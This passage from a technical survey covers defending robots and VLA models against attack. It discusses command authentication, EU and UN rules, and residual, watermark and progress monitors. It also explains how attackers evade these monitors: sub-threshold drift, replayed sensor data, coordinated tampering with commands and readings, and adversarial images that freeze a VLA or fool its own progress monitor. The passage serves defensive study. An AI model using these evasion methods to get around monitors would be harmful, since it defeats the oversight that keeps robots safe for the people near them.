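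OAT, which Zhichuang Sun and colleagues presented in 2020, verifies the execution of single operations on small ARM devices, such as one injection by a syringe pump. The device records the path the program takes through its code and checks that data the developers marked as critical has not changed unexpectedly. It then signs a compact record, and the verifier traces through the program to check whether the recorded path was possible. OAT increased running time by an average of 2.7%, and its records took 97% less space than full traces.

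The verifier learns of a problem only after the operation, so OAT provides evidence of an attack but doesn't block the movement. OAT is also less informative about neural networks, because a VLA typically runs the same sequence of calculations whether it moves the bowl to the stove or to the plate. The difference lies in billions of parameters and intermediate values, and marking all of them as critical data would probably be too slow.

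*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) checks at run time whether MAVLink exchanges between programs follow a formal description of the protocol. In simulated missions with 100 waypoints, the added delay was small in absolute terms but large compared with the baseline, which was under 30 microseconds because all the software ran on one computer. Messages between a ground station and a drone typically take 2 to 5 milliseconds, so the added delay should be proportionally much smaller in practice.

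*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* proposes moving authentication and attestation into separate protected hardware, where they would not compete with time-critical tasks for the same processor. This could avoid the delays that limited SCATE, but the robot would still need a way to handle commands whose checks finish late.

### Authentic commands from a deceived model

All these protections can work as designed while a robot does what an attacker wants. If a misspelled instruction makes a VLA choose the plate, genuine software still issues the command with a valid MAC and a correct counter, and the command arrives on time. The same is true of a backdoored model or an intruder with stolen credentials, because their commands also appear to come from an authorized source.

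This limit appeared in drones before it appeared in VLAs. A US military research programme called HACMS produced SMACCMPilot, an autopilot that accepted only authenticated and correctly formed messages. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) explains that the autopilot remained vulnerable to correctly formed messages with harmful effects. Commands therefore need an authorization check as well as authentication.

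Authenticated commands still help investigators. A protected log can show whether the model or the authorization check introduced the wrong destination, but only if they sign their messages with separate private keys rather than a shared key.

### What the rules require

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes to that software.

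Section 1.2.1 extends these duties to the control system, which must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard either, so a safe response to dropped commands is a legal requirement. The regulation does not prescribe MACs, counters or expiry times, so manufacturers have to derive these measures from their own risk assessments.

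ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now includes cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers complete robot applications and cells. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not cover household robots.

For road vehicles, Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 lists false, altered and replayed messages among the threats that manufacturers must consider. Where the risk is relevant, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, and the manufacturer must protect stored cryptographic keys. The annex is less strict about internal networks, such as a CAN bus, where manufacturers should consider ways to detect malicious messages. The regulation doesn't require SecOC by name, and manufacturers may use another measure if it is appropriate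 to the risk.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers of most connected products, including household robots, to protect data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorized.

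## Comparing commanded motion with measured motion

A motor drive usually sends an acknowledgement when it accepts an authenticated command, but this shows only that some device received the message, not that the joint moved. An intruder on the bus may be able to forge the acknowledgement. Adding a MAC to it doesn't help if the intruder has replaced the drive's firmware, because the drive then computes valid tags for false replies. Even an uncompromised drive can acknowledge a command just before the joint jams.

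Engineers can instead check the motion itself. A program predicts the robot's motion from its commands, sensors measure the actual motion, and the difference between the two is called the residual. A large residual means something is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from a fault.

### Adding up small differences

Suppose a joint should turn at 0.50 radians per second (rad/s), but its sensor measures 0.56. The residual is 0.06 rad/s. One such reading means little, because friction, heavy objects and sensor noise also cause differences. A monitor can therefore add up the residuals:

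Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − 0.02)

Here rₖ is the residual at sample k, and the allowance of 0.02 covers ordinary errors. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.20. Each residual of 0.06 adds 0.04, so S reaches 0.20 at the fifth sample and 0.24 at the sixth, which triggers the alarm. At ten samples per second, this takes 0.6 seconds. By then the joint has turned 0.036 radians too far, which puts a gripper 60 cm from the joint about 2.2 cm out of position.

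A threshold of 0.40 would cause fewer false alarms, but the alarm would come only at the 11th sample.

An attacker who keeps the error at 0.02 rad/s never triggers the alarm, because S stays at zero. But in ten seconds the joint turns 0.2 radians too far, and the gripper ends up 12 cm to one side. The attack works only if the monitor compares speeds alone. If it also compared positions, with a limit of 0.05 radians, it would detect the error after about 2.5 seconds.

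Positions are easy to compare when the commands are absolute joint angles. If the monitor instead calculates the expected position by adding up commanded speeds over time, its errors add up too. A harmless error of 0.005 rad/s would reach a limit of 0.05 rad after ten seconds and cause a false alarm.

### Predicting a surgical robot's next movement

A model can also predict the effect of a command before the motors receive it. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues built a detector that does this for the Raven II, the surgical robot whose motor commands their malware altered (*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, 2016). The detector models the motors and the three joints that most affect the position of the instrument's tip. Each prediction takes about 0.011 milliseconds, well within the robot's control cycle of 1 millisecond.

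The detector looks for commands that would make the tip jump more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 milliseconds. The model's estimate of the instrument's insertion depth was off by 1.3 mm on average, so absolute position would be a poor test for such a small jump. The detector instead checks motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed, and raises an alarm only if all three are abnormal. Alemzadeh and colleagues set the limits from 600 attack-free runs.

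| Attack | Detector | Harmful cases detected, % | False positives, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| False surgeon inputs | Model-based | 89.8 | 12.4 |
| False surgeon inputs | Robot's own checks | 53.3 | 7.7 |
| Altered motor commands | Model-based | 99.8 | 11.8 |
| Altered motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0 | 4.6 |

The model detects more attacks, and does so before the arm jumps, but it also raises more false alarms. A 12% false positive rate would be a serious problem if every alarm stopped the robot during an operation. However, these figures come from runs with simulated attacks, so the false positives were apparently injections too weak to cause a jump. The rate in ordinary surgery could be quite different.

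Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the detector as close to the motors as possible, which leaves an intruder less opportunity to change a command after the check. On the Raven II, the last computer before the motor controllers is a simple 8-bit microcontroller that may be too slow to run the detector's model, so they suggest running it on separate trusted hardware. The detector also needs to know the arm's current position, and one of the attacks they list falsifies the position readings.

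### Control invariants for drones and rovers

A control invariant is a relation between a vehicle's commands and its motion that holds as long as the vehicle follows its controller and the laws of physics. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, expressed these relations with two equations:

x′ = A·x + B·u and y = C·x + D·u

Here x is the vehicle's current state, u is its target (such as a roll angle of 10 degrees), x′ is the next state and y is the predicted output. Equations of the same form can describe all four-rotor drones. A program finds the numbers in A, B, C and D from recorded flights, and about five flights were enough for one drone.

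The monitor runs this model alongside the real controller and averages the squared difference between predicted and measured motion over a time window. At the end of each window, it clears the total and resets the model to the measured state, which keeps small modelling errors from building up. For one drone, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold for roll was 91. Choi and colleagues give this threshold in degrees, but their algorithm squares the error, so 91 corresponds to a constant error of about 9.5 degrees.

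The tests covered 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. The monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. It raised no false alarms in 220 normal missions, 20 per combination, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of about one false alarm in 70 missions.

Detection time depended on the attack. The monitor took 0.1 seconds to detect a falsified motion sensor on a drone and 0.6 seconds to detect false GPS readings on a rover. A changed control parameter took 1.1 seconds to detect because its effect on the motion developed slowly. Wind of up to 25 metres per second caused little error, but the error rose sharply at 30 metres per second, making a false alarm more likely.

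An earlier detector gave similar results on a small wheeled robot. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that false positives and missed attacks each averaged less than 1% over 20 experiments, with average delays of no more than 0.40 seconds.

Residual tests should work even though a VLA's path varies from run to run, because the monitor compares each movement with the command for that moment. Contact is harder to handle than free flight. When a gripper presses against a counter, it stops before completing the commanded motion, so the residual grows even without an attack.

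Choi and colleagues assumed an attacker who interferes from outside and cannot access the control program. Their monitor runs inside that program, so malware there could switch it off. They also concede that an attacker might imitate the vehicle's normal behaviour closely enough to escape detection.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) demonstrated such attacks a year later on drones and rovers protected by control invariants, an extended Kalman filter, or both. The filter combines a model's predictions with sensor readings, and the monitor tests the residual between them. The attacker has malicious software on the vehicle and can learn the detection thresholds from five to seven missions.

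Small, intermittent changes to the sensor readings made a real drone stray an average of 11 metres from its path on a 50-metre flight when it was protected by control invariants, and 8 metres when it was protected by the Kalman filter. Using both monitors still left a deviation of 8 metres, because an attacker who stays below the stricter threshold also stays below the other one.

Delays can also escape detection. Dash and colleagues held back data for periods shorter than the monitoring window, which lengthened rover missions by more than 50% and drone missions by about 30%. A warehouse could lose a lot of working time this way without an alarm.

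The monitors were weakest when a drone changed from one flight phase to another. When the drone began to land, its predicted and actual roll angles differed by up to 11 degrees even without an attack. A fixed threshold has to allow for that difference at all times. In one test, an attack timed for this moment made the drone keep climbing instead of landing when commanded. In simulation, the same kind of attack caused crashes.

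A stricter threshold reduces the damage. With the limits that Choi and colleagues had set for another drone, the deviation in a simulated 50-metre flight was only 4 metres. But a stricter threshold causes more false alarms in wind or with noisy sensors. Dash and colleagues suggest using different thresholds for different flight phases and varying the length of the window, but they did not test either idea.

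A threshold therefore limits tampering but doesn't rule it out. In the joint example, the position limit of 0.05 radians still lets an attacker move the gripper up to 3 cm off course. That may not matter when the robot is putting down a bowl, but it would be far too much for a surgical instrument.

### Secret variations that expose replayed data

An attacker can also defeat a residual test by recording sensor data during normal operation and replaying it during an attack. If the robot is repeating the same job, the old data matches the current commands, and the residual stays small. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) points out that such an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the system.

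Physical watermarking makes replayed sensor data recognizable. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli published the founding paper, *Secure Control against Replay Attacks*, in 2009. The controller adds small, secret random variations to its commands, and their effects appear in genuine sensor data. Replayed data contain the effects of old variations instead of the current ones.

For example, a controller could add +0.03 or −0.03 rad/s to a joint's speed, choosing the sign at random ten times per second. The monitor subtracts the normal speed from each measurement, multiplies the difference by the variation the controller is adding at that moment, and averages the products. The average is about 0.03² = 0.0009 for genuine data and about zero for replayed data, whose old variations are unrelated to the new ones.

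Sensor noise makes this difference harder to detect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 rad/s, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average is below 0.00045. A test on 25 samples takes 2.5 seconds, misses about 4% of replays and gives a false alarm about 0.6% of the time. Run back to back, these tests raise about nine false alarms per hour. A test on 100 samples makes both errors very rare, but gives the attacker ten seconds before the first alarm.

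Stronger variations would shorten the delay but make the motion less accurate. At a reach of 60 cm, each variation in the example already moves the gripper by 1.8 mm. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) therefore evaluates a watermark by how quickly it exposes attacks and how much it degrades control performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns an unknown system's parameters during operation and adjusts the watermark to balance the two. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together. Adding the watermark only at intervals also reduces the loss of performance.

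Most of this research concerns linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time, so its results may not carry over to an arm that grasps and pushes objects. The watermark also has to stay secret. An intruder who can read the current commands and has a good model of the robot could calculate what the sensors should report and send that instead of a recording.

### A sensor the attacker does not control

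An attacker who can alter both the commands and the measurements can make them match. For example, the attacker could double every displacement sent to the drive and halve every displacement reported back. If the controller orders 1 cm, the gripper moves 2 cm and the monitor receives a report of 1 cm. Watermarking the commands with small secret variations doesn't help, because the attacker's changes double and then halve those variations too.

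The monitor needs at least one sensor that the attacker doesn't control. This could be a camera above the counter or a motion sensor on the gripper, with its own connection and its own key. A camera could also reveal a shifted zero position, which the joint readings don't show. Adding a second sensor doesn't provide this protection if both sensors send their data through the same compromised computer.

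Remote-controlled robots have a similar problem because their position data cross the internet. *Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks* proposes two redundant channels in each direction. A program at each end compares the real robots' positions with those of a model, and another program selects the channel with the more plausible data. The second program cannot select genuine data if an attacker controls both channels.

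### Comparing images, joint readings and actions

*ActFovea*, the runtime safeguard published in July 2026, applies the idea of a residual to VLAs. It uses the joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the camera image and how it should move within it. It compares this prediction with the real image, and checks whether the images are fresh and whether the joints moved as the actions require. A weighted average of these comparisons gives a risk score, and the pattern of disagreements suggests the cause.

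If the images are late, ActFovea shifts them to match the gripper's current position. If the actions drift, it executes a smaller part of the chunk or reduces the movement, and then queries the model again. It also checks the resulting actions before the robot executes them.

The experiments used π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 runs per condition. The drift was a smooth error in the action chunk, similar to the one in SilentDrift. The delayed images were three frames old, and the overlay was a checkered pattern added to the camera images. The table gives task success in percent and includes two simpler safeguards.

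| Condition | No safeguard | Shorter action chunks | Hold when images are old | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 93.0 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| Action drift | 83.1 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Delayed images | 76.2 | 70.7 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Overlay | 49.3 | 32.4 | 48.5 | 90.3 |

ActFovea improved success by 7.0 percentage points under drift and 9.8 under delay. Querying the model more often did almost as well under drift, so the drift result is weak evidence for the more complex ActFovea. The delay result is more convincing because both simpler safeguards made the robot perform worse. False alarms did not reduce success in undisturbed runs, but this doesn't show how often they occurred.

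The large gain against the overlay depends on when the overlay appears. The pattern appeared only after a short clean period, and ActFovea used a clean image from that period to repair the later ones. If an attacker put up a patch before the robot started, ActFovea would not have this clean image.

When the same old image keeps arriving, ActFovea abandons the task. Its safe-failure procedure may reverse the last movement slightly, then stops the arm and leaves the gripper's command unchanged. This happened in all 2,000 runs with replayed images. After detection, the robot executed an average of two more small actions, compared with 259 when the procedure was switched off. These counts exclude any actions executed before the monitor detected the replay.

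"Safe" here means the arm stops moving, and the paper does not claim that this prevents collisions. The procedure also gives an attacker who can replay images a reliable way to freeze the robot. Freezing is usually better than letting the arm continue blindly, but as with other stops, this depends on what the arm is holding.

ActFovea's tests were all in simulation and used fixed disturbances rather than an attacker who knew about the monitor. They also excluded tampering after ActFovea has approved an action, though its check on joint movement might detect a changed command from the resulting motion.

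### Progress monitors

A residual test does not detect freezing, because the residual is zero when the model commands no movement and the arm stays still. The natural test for freezing is a progress monitor, which checks whether the robot is getting closer to completing its task.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, published in October, estimate progress from the internal signals of a VLA. They recorded these signals from π0.5 during successful runs and labelled each moment with the share of the run that remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A simple linear formula learned to predict this share. During a new run, the monitor calculates

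score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/T)

where t is the time elapsed and T is the average length of a successful run. A high score means that the robot has fallen behind.

If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the arm freezes after four, the predicted share of the task remaining should stay near 0.8. Nine seconds into the task, the expected share is 0.55, so the score is 0.25. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the monitor would raise the alarm about five seconds after the freeze. A lower threshold would raise it sooner but would also flag more runs that are merely slow.

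Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the Progress Probes monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 19% of the failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. On average, it detected failures 60% of the way through the run. A competing monitor, SAFE-LSTM, caught 72% and was slightly faster, but it needs examples of failed runs for training, while Progress Probes needs only successful ones. Each Progress Probes check takes 0.026 milliseconds.

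At these error rates, a household robot that completes 100 tasks a day would raise about five false alarms daily, and more than a third of its failures would go undetected. A freeze might be easier to detect than the average failure because all progress stops, but the paper does not report results for freezes separately.

In tests of six tasks on a real arm, the AUC for distinguishing failed moments from successful ones was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans change the image too little to affect the model's internal signals. They report an overall average of 0.78, although the six listed values average 0.72.

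The monitors in this comparison were tested only on failures that arose naturally, so the results don't show whether Progress Probes would detect FreezeVLA. It might detect the original attack, which optimizes the image only for the token that stops the arm. But the monitor reads the internal signals of the same model that the attacker is deceiving, so an attacker with white-box access could try to find images that freeze the arm and also make the predicted share fall at the normal pace. This would probably require a sequence of changing images, so it would be harder for someone who can only put up a fixed pattern.

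A separate monitor that tracks the bowl with its own camera and program would be harder to deceive, because the attacker would have to mislead two systems at once. It could also check whether the bowl is moving towards the stove or the plate. Progress Probes may miss that difference, since a robot that carries the bowl to the wrong place at the usual speed can appear to make normal progress.
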